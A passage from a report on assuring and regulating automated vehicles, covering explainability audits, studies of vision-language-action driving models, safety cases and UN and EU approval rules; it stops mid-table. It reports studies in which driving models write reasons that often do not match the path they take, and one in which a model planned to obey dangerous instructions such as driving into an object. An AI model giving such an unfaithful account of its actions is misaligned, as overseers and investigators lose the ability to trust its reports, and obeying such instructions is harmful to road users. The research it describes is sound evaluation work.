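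They then asked whether the pattern of reliance could predict bad plans. They hypothesised that a model is fragile if it depends heavily on a small area or on one camera. They measured how concentrated the important regions were across all the images, within each camera's view, and between cameras, and combined the three measures into a risk score.

The score had a rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would be perfect) with the distance between the planned path and the one a human had driven. It was better at predicting collisions, defined as planned paths that overlapped an obstacle. Given a random pair of plans, one colliding and one collision-free, it ranked the colliding one as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was about the same on scenes that Yang and colleagues had not used to fit the score. Ranking plans by the number and layout of objects in the scene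 was much less accurate, at 55% to 64%, so the score was not just detecting busy streets.

Yang and colleagues' method of flagging risky plans is informative, but it is a weak basis for approving or rejecting a car. When they flagged the riskiest tenth of unfamiliar plans, they caught only about 40% of the plans with the largest errors. The analysis took between 3 and 21 minutes per scene, so it is still too slow to warn a moving car. The models planned from recordings and never drove, so the study could not show how their errors would have developed.

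Concentration also does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. A model that bases a decision almost entirely on a child stepping into the road would look fragile by these measures, while one that bases it on a long row of railings might look robust.

Guo and colleagues address this with outside knowledge. Their audit removes one object at a time from the list that the model passes to its planning stage, and measures how much the plan changes. It then estimates from the object's position, speed and type whether it could physically affect the car. Leaving out a further adjustment for how stable the reliance is across conditions, the suspicion score is:

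influence on the plan × (1 − physical relevance)

If a trailer parked in a field has an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.05, it scores 0.86, and the audit flags it. A child running towards the road may have the same influence, but her relevance is high, so the audit sets her score to zero.

In artificial scenes where the researchers knew which objects mattered, the audit scored 0.92 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the next-best method scored 0.50. The researchers also audited SparseDrive, a published driving model, on real recordings. On average, relevant road users influenced its plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some individual frames an irrelevant object influenced the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual measures of planning error by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer could report an excellent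 error score without discovering this problem.

The audit defines relevance narrowly, though. Under its formula, a stationary person outside the car's path has almost no physical relevance. The audit could therefore flag a model for relying on the woman with the pram if it slowed down while she stood at the kerb, although a careful driver would do the same. The audit could also miss the railings if the model never lists them as an object.

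Finding a bad cue does not remove it from the model. *CausalVAD* (2026) retrains planners to rely less on such coincidences, and argues that adding an unreliable explanation module to a model that learned them may not be a workable way to build trust. This is clearly true of the railings model, because the children at the brick-walled school need the car to slow down, whatever explanation it produces.

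### Do the stated reasons steer the car?

Many vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before producing a path, which seems to make their reasons easier to assess. An authority might take text such as "slowing for children near the school" as the reason for the vehicle's action. Several recent studies have tested whether the path depends on the text.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built about 50,000 training examples from real driving and trained models with different parts of the information left out. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed the quality of the plans, but leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made them much worse. A model trained without images or reasoning planned at least as well as the full version, which also suggests that the planning test was not very demanding.

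These results compare models trained in different ways, so they do not establish whether a single trained model uses the reasoning it writes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each of four models write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited text and the same camera images. One edit reversed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and another deleted the text. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning.

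The table shows how much the path changed, as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side (left or right) stated in the model's text.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | No effect | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
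| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what the text meant. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, yet deleting its reasoning changed almost nothing. This suggests that the text normally adds little to what the model already gets from the cameras, although wrong text can shift the path.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak. That judgement depends partly on the comparison with blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

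The last column is more worrying, since 71 of 155 is no better than a coin toss. Part of the mismatch may come from the measure, because Alpamayo's text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car can nudge left and end up further right if the road bends right. But an investigator who read "nudge left" in the log would learn almost nothing about where the car was heading.

The researchers also erased objects from the images, such as a stopped truck that the model's text had given as the reason. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the reasoning responded to the scene, but the new path did not always match the new text.

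A model could also write sensible reasons without understanding what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects affected the car and what would happen if something changed. At a green light, for instance, the car proceeds because of the light, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter if she stepped out, and a parked car on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in planning paths (−0.1), although a comparison of 13 models could easily miss a moderate link. Some low scores may also reflect poor formatting, because the scoring program marked answers wrong if it could not read them.

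Asking a model to reason about alternatives does not necessarily help. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained models on accident videos to consider whether the accident would have happened without its cause. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then chose to stop in 46% of the cases where stopping was right, up from 22%, but kept its speed in only 45% of the cases where that was right, down from 59%. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden. The training made the models more cautious but no better at identifying the danger.

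Some evidence suggests that better reasoning leads to better conduct. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a separate model to check whether each step of a driving model's reasoning fitted the scene, the previous step and the final path. They rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. In artificially edited images of rare situations, such as a fallen tree blocking the lane, the driving model responded to the relevant change 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model. This supports the view that reasons predict conduct in new situations. However, Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check without using its stated reasoning to compute its path.

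*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to improve the training examples instead. It takes both the path and the reasons from a rule-based planner, whose internal steps show exactly which constraints and safety checks determined the path, so the reasons accurately explain that planner's choice. A network that learns to reproduce both may still generate them separately, so assessors would have to run Manalu and colleagues' tests on it before treating its stated reasons as the cause of its path.

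### Planners that weigh people's reasons

Another approach builds the reasons into the choice of path. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation from Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, starts from interviews with experts about ambiguous everyday situations. The experts' reasons ranged from broad norms to details of handling the car. Several usually applied at once, and their importance depended on the situation.

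Suryana translates such reasons into a form a computer can score, and adds a supervisory layer beside the existing planner. The planner proposes several paths, and the layer scores how well each path serves the reasons of each person involved. The layer then combines these scores with a term for balance between people and selects a path.

His main example is overtaking a cyclist. The simplified version below uses invented scores from 0 to 1 for a road with a solid centre line. The final score is the average minus half the gap between the best-served and worst-served parties.

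| Path | Passenger (time) | Cyclist (space) | Lawmaker (solid line) | Average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Pass close, within the lane | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pass wide, over the line | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The car passes wide of the cyclist if the other lane is clear. If a lorry is coming, the car can only stay behind the cyclist or squeeze past. It would squeeze past if it used the average alone, but the balance term keeps it behind.

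Unlike a strict ranking of rules, this method lets a large benefit to one person outweigh a small breach of a rule. It also produces a causal account of the choice that can serve as a justification, because the company can truthfully tell the cyclist that their need for space decided it. But someone has to choose the scores and the size of the balance term. If the penalty were a tenth of the gap instead of half, the car would squeeze past the cyclist.

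The layer can also weigh only the reasons that reach it. If the network fails to detect the children at the brick-walled school, the layer does not score them. Suryana therefore argues that the whole system, from perception to control, has to respond to reasons. He also finds that measurements of behaviour can capture part of tracking but cannot establish tracing, because data about how a car moves cannot identify a person who understands the car and will answer for it.

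### Should approval require explanations?

The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of automated vehicles called for explainable decisions in 2020. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, gave similar advice, which the Law Commission reported in a preliminary consultation paper. As Omeiza and Kunze quote it, the advice was that "decisions by automated systems must be explainable" and that investigators should be able to question the system after an incident. Omeiza and Kunze complain that the consultation paper did not set out detailed requirements.

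The British government left explainability and cyber security out of its draft safety principles as "best dealt with elsewhere". *Automated vehicles* points to another document that sets out the government's approach to cyber security, but does not identify where explainability is dealt with.

The case for leaving explanation out of the principles is that they guide a decision about whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally. How well a car explains itself doesn't affect whether it meets that test. The duty to give an account also belongs to a company, so it fits better in rules for companies. A requirement that cars state their reasons could even backfire, because the easiest way to comply would be to add a language model that writes plausible text. Evidence from Manalu and colleagues suggests that such text can be a poor guide to what the car will do.

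The case for assessing a car's reasons and explanations is that approving the car relies on a prediction from limited tests. If the authority does not know what the car responded to, it cannot tell how far the results apply elsewhere. Rules for companies may take effect only after someone has been hurt, when it is too late to learn that the car was slowing for railings. Explanations can also matter to people who were never in danger of a crash, such as a wheelchair user who wants to know why cars keep failing to wait for her.

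Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "explanation" for records, justifications and causal accounts alike. Rules about what companies must keep and whom they must answer can reasonably cover records and justifications. The causal account belongs in the decision to approve the vehicle because it bears directly on whether the vehicle will drive safely. The vehicle doesn't have to give this account in words. A developer can run the same simulated street with and without the children, then with and without the railings, and give the authority all four results.

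## The safety case: joining the evidence into an argument

When a developer gives an authority four simulated drives past a school as evidence, the authority needs to know what they are meant to show. An application for approval may contain millions of test results, along with audits, sensor specifications and crash records. A safety case explains how this evidence supports a conclusion. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

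The public inquiry into the 1988 explosion that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace this history and describe the notation that many engineers now use. The notation shows a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Each claim branches into sub-claims that support it, until every branch ends in evidence. The finished case gives reasons to believe the main claim but does not prove it, and new information can overturn those reasons.

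### A small safety case for yielding to pedestrians

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its car treats people properly at crossings without lights. It starts with the top claim that version 12 of the software, driving in daylight on dry streets with a 30 mph limit, yields as a careful and competent driver would. The claim names one version and one set of conditions because evidence about other versions or conditions may not apply.

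The developer then splits the claim into testable parts. At 30 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes firmly, at 4 m/s², needs about 29 metres to stop. The developer therefore requires the car to detect anyone near the crossing from at least 30 metres away.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects people from 30 metres | 3,000 recorded approaches, no late detections | The recordings resemble the streets where it will drive | Only 40 of them include a pram |
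| Within a second, it recognises that someone is about to cross | Simulated encounters | Simulated people move like real ones | They always face the road before stepping out |
| Once it decides to yield, it stops within 30 metres | Track tests with dummies | The brakes and tyres are sound | The operator postpones maintenance |
| Every car runs the version that passed | Release records | Each new version repeats the tests | An update changes a situation the tests omit |

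The first row reports 3,000 approaches without a late detection. By the formula used earlier for deaths, this shows only that the true rate of late detection is below about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A fleet that approaches people at crossings 5,000 times a day could still detect someone late five times a day. For prams, the 40 approaches show only that the rate is below about 7%.

The step from the sub-claims to the top claim has a worse problem. Suppose all four sub-claims are true, and a woman with a pram turns to step out when the car is 30 metres away. The car takes a second to recognise what she is doing, and travels 13 metres in that time. It needs 29 metres to stop but has only 17 left, so it reaches the crossing at about 22 mph. This can happen even though every test was accurate, because nobody had added up the delays.

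Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. The doubt may be about whether the claim is true, whether the evidence is reliable or whether the evidence supports the claim. Here the developer could add a sub-claim that the car slows to 23 mph whenever it detects someone near the kerb, roughly as a careful driver does. At that speed it could stop in time.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 provides a minimum list of topics that a safety case should address, without prescribing how to write or arrange it. The list extends beyond driving to matters such as charging, towing and maintenance, which is valuable because it helps developers address hazards they might otherwise overlook. The standard also calls in several places for a statement of the argument's limitations. It does not specify how often a car may fail to yield.

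Its other main contribution is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the case, including after release. For the crossing, the developer might count how often the car brakes harder than 4 m/s² for someone it should have anticipated. If the case assumes at most one such event in 10,000 approaches and the fleet records five, the claim that the car recognises people in time is in serious doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer must then correct the software or the argument.

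Crash counts can also test the safety case, but only after crashes have happened. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, calls them lagging indicators and contrasts them with leading indicators, which detect hazardous behaviour earlier. The developer also has to show that a leading indicator is linked to harm, because it is useful only if that link exists.

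### Waymo's layers of hazards

The same 2023 paper sets out how Waymo builds its own safety case. The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards behind that claim into three layers:

- **Architectural hazards** are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit.
- **Behavioural hazards** come from the driving, such as passing too close to someone.
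- **In-service operational hazards** come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo also records five aspects of what each test covers: how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to one, which skill the test examines (obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions), whether the car was working normally, and whether the result concerns single events or overall rates.

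Mapping what each test covers makes gaps easy to find. Waymo's collision avoidance test, which compares the car with the NIEON reference driver, covers only conflicts that other people start, with the car in working order. It provides no evidence about conflicts the car creates itself, for example by creeping towards a woman with a pram, so another test has to cover those. An authority could ask any developer for the same kind of map.

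### Twelve criteria for a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a version is ready for the road. In simplified form, they are:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and whether the remedies work |
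| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and with what consequences |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
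| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in set scenarios and in ordinary driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
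| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, tracked until someone resolves them |
| Field safety | Problems in the working fleet, with the option of suspending service |

The criteria cover much more than crash rates. One of them, impeded progress, covers delays to other vehicles. Some assess the company's processes instead of the car's driving, so a release could look safe on the road and still fail because engineers had not finished analysing its hazards.

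The woman with the pram should benefit most from the criteria on traffic rules and vulnerable road users. For the vulnerable road users criterion, Waymo qualitatively reviews notable events and results from the other criteria, and compares them with context-dependent targets. This review can pick up a pattern of frightening behaviour that no single score would show. But the paper doesn't give the targets, so an outsider cannot tell how much frightening behaviour Waymo would accept.

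Waymo has no fixed formula for combining the twelve results, and no result formally outranks the others. It uses judgement because it knows no way to add up such different risks. It says a single event has been enough to block a deployment. Judgement is probably unavoidable, though it could let Waymo excuse a poor result on pedestrians because of a good one elsewhere. Still, Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a standard after seeing the results.

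### Who decides

Each method has an owner, who maintains it, proposes targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release and is accountable for the decision.

The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage, driving more of the miles in one city than another, or installing the software in a few cars first. Capping the mileage limits the total harm if the board is wrong, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a person each time they encounter one of the cars.

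This structure partly meets the tracing condition, because particular people must understand each part of the evidence and others must answer for the release. Whether it succeeds depends on what the board members know. For example, the owner of the pedestrian analysis may know that the simulated people always face the road, but that fact can affect the decision only if it is still included after two rounds of summary.

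### How Waymo assesses its own case

Waymo checks the argument through what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers work down from the main claim, asking whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough to support the claim. They also work up from the evidence, asking how rigorous it is and whether it covers everything it should. Waymo also checks that staff follow the processes the case describes.

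Every criterion produces one claim, which needs support showing that the criterion is reasonable and that a named method provides credible evidence that the car meets it. For the collision avoidance test, the safety case would have to justify both the use of an attentive human as the benchmark and the simulations that compared the car with that benchmark. If the reference driver reacted too slowly, the criterion would be unreasonable even if the car beat that driver in every simulation.

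Waymo writes the case as tables of ordinary sentences instead of a tree diagram. The tables list each argument and its evidence, with separate columns for limitations and counter-arguments. Certified safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, the methods' owners check its accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

Waymo has published the wording of its criteria, its decision process, the form of its argument, its crash results, and some of its benchmarks and test methods. It keeps the completed safety case private, including the evidence, limitations and counter-arguments, along with many of its targets. The 2023 paper says it is about methods, not results. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that no other autonomous vehicle company had shared this much detail about its safety processes. Tesla had shared less. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development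 of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found no information on the safety argument Tesla uses to move software from silent testing in customers' cars to actual operation.

There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of unfixed security weaknesses would help attackers, but that reason applies less to a target for yielding to pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues explain in 2025 that the industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before they can agree on minimum standards. That is why Waymo does not propose targets for everyone, but Waymo could still publish its own.

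### Safety cases for cars that take instructions

With a vision-language-action model, a passenger may tell the car to reverse, overtake or speed up for a yellow light, and the car may obey when it should refuse. Waymo's list does not single out this hazard. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two templates for this part of a safety case, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

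The car must both refuse dangerous instructions and follow suitable ones, because a car that refused everything would meet the first requirement but be useless. Ordinary hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a suitable instruction. They divide driving into nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, U-turns and reversing. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the circumstances. For example, "turn left" is a normal request at a clear junction but a reckless one when a cyclist is coming.

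Yu and colleagues tried the templates on SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. The top claim in the resulting tree is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in a context that includes the simulator and randomly behaving traffic. The tree's branches include processing camera images properly and handling instructions. They work out the two branches on instructions in detail.

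There is little evidence available for such a case. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested its model on 220 simulated routes of about 150 metres each, designed to include difficult situations. The model completed 67% of them without an infraction, far more than earlier models, but it still failed about once every 460 metres. It succeeded in 88% of emergency-braking tests and 53% of give-way tests. These results are good for research but far too weak to support the top claim on a real street.

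The evidence on instructions is more misleading. SimLingo followed 73% of its test instructions, but this is not good evidence for the second template, because the test deliberately included dangerous instructions, such as driving into an object, and counted it as a success when the model planned to obey. Renz and colleagues were testing whether language affected the planned path, and a special setting told the model to comply. The model planned these paths but never drove them.

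The researchers trained the model to refuse unsafe instructions when that setting is off, but they report no refusal rate. The 73% measures obedience, so a safety case could not use it to show that the model refuses unsafe instructions. To measure refusal, a developer would have to give the model safe and dangerous instructions in all nine situations, let it drive, and report both wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances.

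The labels would need checking too. SimLingo labelled the instructions in its training data as safe or unsafe partly by calculating whether the car would hit anything, assuming that other road users would follow fixed paths. An instruction to edge towards the woman with the pram could pass that check as long as the car stopped short of her.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one system in a simulator, and they intend others to extend their templates. Templates for other hazards of learned driving would be useful. One could require evidence that a car slows for children and not for green railings, and another could require evidence that its stated reasons match its path.

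### An argument that the service is ethically acceptable

A sound safety case can still leave out people's objections to a driverless service. Porter and colleagues use the same kind of tree to argue that a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Somebody will always object, so the argument has to show that nobody has a good reason to, given other people's interests.

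The argument rests on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. A fifth, transparency, supports the others by making the decisions and the system open to inspection. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robotaxi service from a city's main railway station. The developer first lists who gains, who bears risk and whose freedom the service limits. A shortened version of the list might look like this:

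| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy, unwanted fellow passengers |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, cameras, pressure to change how they walk |
| Taxi drivers | Perhaps none | Loss of work |

The justice part of the argument then covers the rows together. No group may bear only risks, so the taxi drivers need something in return, such as retraining. People who gain very little should receive more benefit or compensation. The service must not entrench existing inequality, for example by being convenient for most passengers but unusable for disabled ones. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups then adjust the plan until none of them has to accept an unpalatable compromise. If the developer cannot remove an unfair combination, Porter and colleagues'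 working assumption is that it should not deploy the service.

This argument comes closer than an ordinary safety case to addressing whether the driving is justifiable to the people it puts at risk. Wheelchair users, for example, would have a reasonable objection if the cars regularly failed to wait for them. But the argument concerns the decision to deploy the service, so the woman with the pram could accept that decision and still have a complaint about how one car behaved towards her.

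It also has practical weaknesses. There is no agreed way to measure anxiety or limits on autonomy, and Porter and colleagues left trials on real systems for later work. The treatment of consent is awkward too, because pedestrians cannot each agree to meet a driverless car. The paper suggests that a trustworthy regulator may consent for them, but the reasoning is circular if the developer cites the regulator's approval as part of its argument and the regulator relies on that argument to give approval.

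The paper leaves responsibility to a separate argument because assigning it raises distinct legal questions. A developer could therefore complete the ethics case without naming anyone who must answer to the woman, so the ethics case cannot replace the accountability that the law has to provide.

### Can developers judge their own arguments?

The developer usually writes the safety case, because it knows the system best. In 2021, Waymo proposed that American regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. The danger is that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. Favarò and colleagues report that she also criticises the tree structure, because its separate branches can make each claim seem independent of the others.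 This is what went wrong in the crossing example, where each team tested its own part and nobody checked the total delay.

A tidy structure can also make weak evidence look stronger. For example, the tree format allows a developer to cite SimLingo's results as support for the claim "sufficiently safe". Favarò and colleagues accept that the quality of an argument does not imply the quality of the driving system. An authority that judges a safety case by how well it is written may therefore approve an unsafe car.

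To judge the small case for yielding, reviewers would need to understand machine learning, statistics, brakes and pedestrian behaviour. They would also need the recordings, because they could not tell from a summary of 3,000 successful approaches that only 40 included a pram. Without the recordings, reviewers can check whether the argument is coherent but have to take the evidence on trust.

The usual safeguard against a biased safety case is independent assessment. Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who own the methods, which is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but all of them still work for the company that wants to release the car. An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient, unless the developer chooses and pays the assessor and can hire a different one next time. It would be safer for the authority to appoint the assessor, even if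 the developer pays, and to guarantee the assessor access to the raw results.

Another reply is to have someone search for evidence against the case. Waymo's column of counter-arguments is a start, but according to its template it mainly records why the company rejected alternative approaches, not attempts to make the car fail. A separate team could spend a month varying pedestrians' clothes, posture and timing to look for any that version 12 does not yield to. Yu and colleagues note that researchers have also used language models to find gaps in safety arguments. If the team finds no failures, that is reassuring only to the extent that the team had the skill, time and access to find them, so the case should state what the team tried.

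Britain's 2024 Act imposes liability for false statements, which should deter a developer from inventing tests or hiding failures that it has to disclose. This liability will not apply to managers who sincerely and carefully, but wrongly, concluded that their simulated pedestrians were realistic.

The threat of prosecution also depends on how precisely the developer writes. A prosecutor could hardly disprove a statement as vague as "the car responds appropriately to pedestrians". But if the developer states that the car made 3,000 approaches to pedestrians, including 40 to people with prams, and detected nobody late, an inspector can check that against the recordings.

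## What authorities and operators can demand before deployment

An inspector can check a developer's claim about 3,000 approaches to pedestrians only if a law or a contract gives someone the right to see the recordings. As of 2026, that right depends on where the car will drive.

*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) distinguishes European type approval from American self-certification by when the risk of relying on bad evidence is greatest. Under type approval, that is before sale, when an authority works from test records, delegated inspections and the approval file, while under self-certification it is after sale, when the regulator searches companies' reports for defects. If a network has learned to creep towards pedestrians, the first reports under self-certification will therefore come from pedestrians who have already encountered the behaviour on the road.

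European authorities must also keep checking samples of approved vehicles as they leave the factory. These checks are useful for brakes, whose quality can vary from car to car. But every car receives the same copy of the network, so inspecting more cars will not reveal a driving fault that the approval tests missed.

### Two UN texts, one of them binding

The UN vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026. They share their technical content but differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, including Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and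 how to use it.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave them six months to do so. The forum may not adopt the accompanying guidance until March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first applications could arrive before the guidance is final.

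Mutual recognition spares manufacturers from repeating the same assessment in dozens of countries, but it leaves people in all of those countries dependent on the skill of one authority. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also applied to those that receive an approval, and Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. Road rules also differ between countries. In feedback on draft approval rules, ETSC argued that an audit alone could not show that a car obeys another country's traffic law. It wanted assessors to drive the car there and check that it detects when it crosses a border.

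### One application under Regulation 185

Suppose a developer wants approval for version 12 of its software, which yields at crossings in daylight on streets with a 30 mph limit. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, examines six things.

The assessment starts with the company's safety management system, its processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk throughout the product's life. Auditors check, for example, that the safety policy covers who is responsible for safety and how the company involves its staff. Proposals from July 2026 would make the guidance on these systems less demanding. One, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete a sentence saying the company should actively develop competence through structured training, and have auditors check instead whether training plans exist. Another would replace "effective communication channels" with a check that channels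 exist. These checks are much easier than confirming that the training or channels work, but a manager may complete every course in the plan and still sign the release without knowing how few standing pedestrians the tests included.

Next, the authority examines whether the simulator, track and road tests are credible enough to support the claims based on them. This examination should reveal, for example, whether the simulated pedestrians always face the road before stepping out.

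The third item is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft's requirements for the driving itself are broad, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and none sets a numerical limit. For version 12, the developer therefore chooses how often the car may detect someone late, and the authority decides whether to accept that figure.

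The authority can then require demonstrations or tests of its own. These are its best protection against a well-written but mistaken argument, though the text guides assessors better in some places than in others. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from September 2026 which found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessments match no requirement. ETSC similarly complained that the draft it reviewed required cars to anticipate hazards but did not explicitly include anticipation in the assessment. An assessor should test anticipation even without a prescribed method.

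The fifth item is the data recorder. The car must store safety-related data about its driving and protect it from tampering. The manufacturer must provide the data in a standard format, with any information needed to interpret it. Under a proposal for the guidance, investigators could retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. The car's display would also show when the system was switched on and off, which would help establish whether the system was driving at the time of a crash. A British paper from September lists open questions about what to record after a car stops itself or leaves its design conditions. These questions matter because a recorder that stopped at the first impact would not capture the car driving on with a pram caught underneath.

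Finally, the developer presents its plan for monitoring the cars in service. It must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. It does not have to fix everything it finds. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the developer would decide what to address by weighing the consequences against the impact of making a change. That is reasonable for learned software, because correcting one behaviour can make another worse, but the authority should also see the list of problems the developer decided not to fix.

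The Commission has also tested some early-warning measures on the American SHRP2 recordings, which include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, following distance correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. The drivers were human, and crashes are so rare that a measure this accurate would still flag a great deal of ordinary driving. A company could use such a measure to decide which recordings to review first.

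In October the Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could ask for one now. If version 12 turns out not to yield to people with prams, the company needs to know how quickly it could restore version 11 or take the cars off the road.

### Europe's own regulation and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in 2026, sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In its original form, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Staff outside the vehicle may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but they may not drive it.

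The original EU text defines unreasonable risk less strictly than the UN's does, as a risk higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". This wording doesn't mention competent and careful driving, although Nolte and colleagues describe both definitions as comparisons with it. A robotaxi could meet the EU standard by matching ordinary taxi drivers, some of whom are tired.

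The manufacturer must fill in a long information document describing the sensors, maps and software architecture, its acceptance criteria and its choice of test scenarios, and state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The entries on the safety concept do not mention training data. In the closest entry, the manufacturer must give the means by which "the realization of ADS logic is determined". An authority could fairly read this as a question about training, because a learned system gets its logic from training, but a manufacturer could also answer it with a paragraph about its engineering process.

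AI that serves as a safety component in a vehicle counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024, but the Act does not apply its rules for high-risk systems directly to vehicles under type approval. Those rules cover training data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The Act obliges the Commission to take them into account when it writes vehicle regulations. An authority can therefore refuse a car for breaking the Act's rules on training data only if vehicle law contains a matching requirement.

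A good argument for this arrangement is that it spares manufacturers two overlapping assessments and avoids a general rule on human oversight, which would be hard to apply to a car that nobody is watching. But an authority's right to ask which drivers the network learned from then depends on how thoroughly the Commission carries over the Act's requirements.

### The same car under other regimes

The table compares what the main regimes provide for. The entries for Britain are partly provisional because the government has not yet finished the detailed rules.

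| | UN Regulation 185 | EU 2022/1426 | Britain | US federal | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who claims the car is safe | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Company applying to be the self-driving entity | Manufacturer, for the vehicle standards only | Manufacturer |
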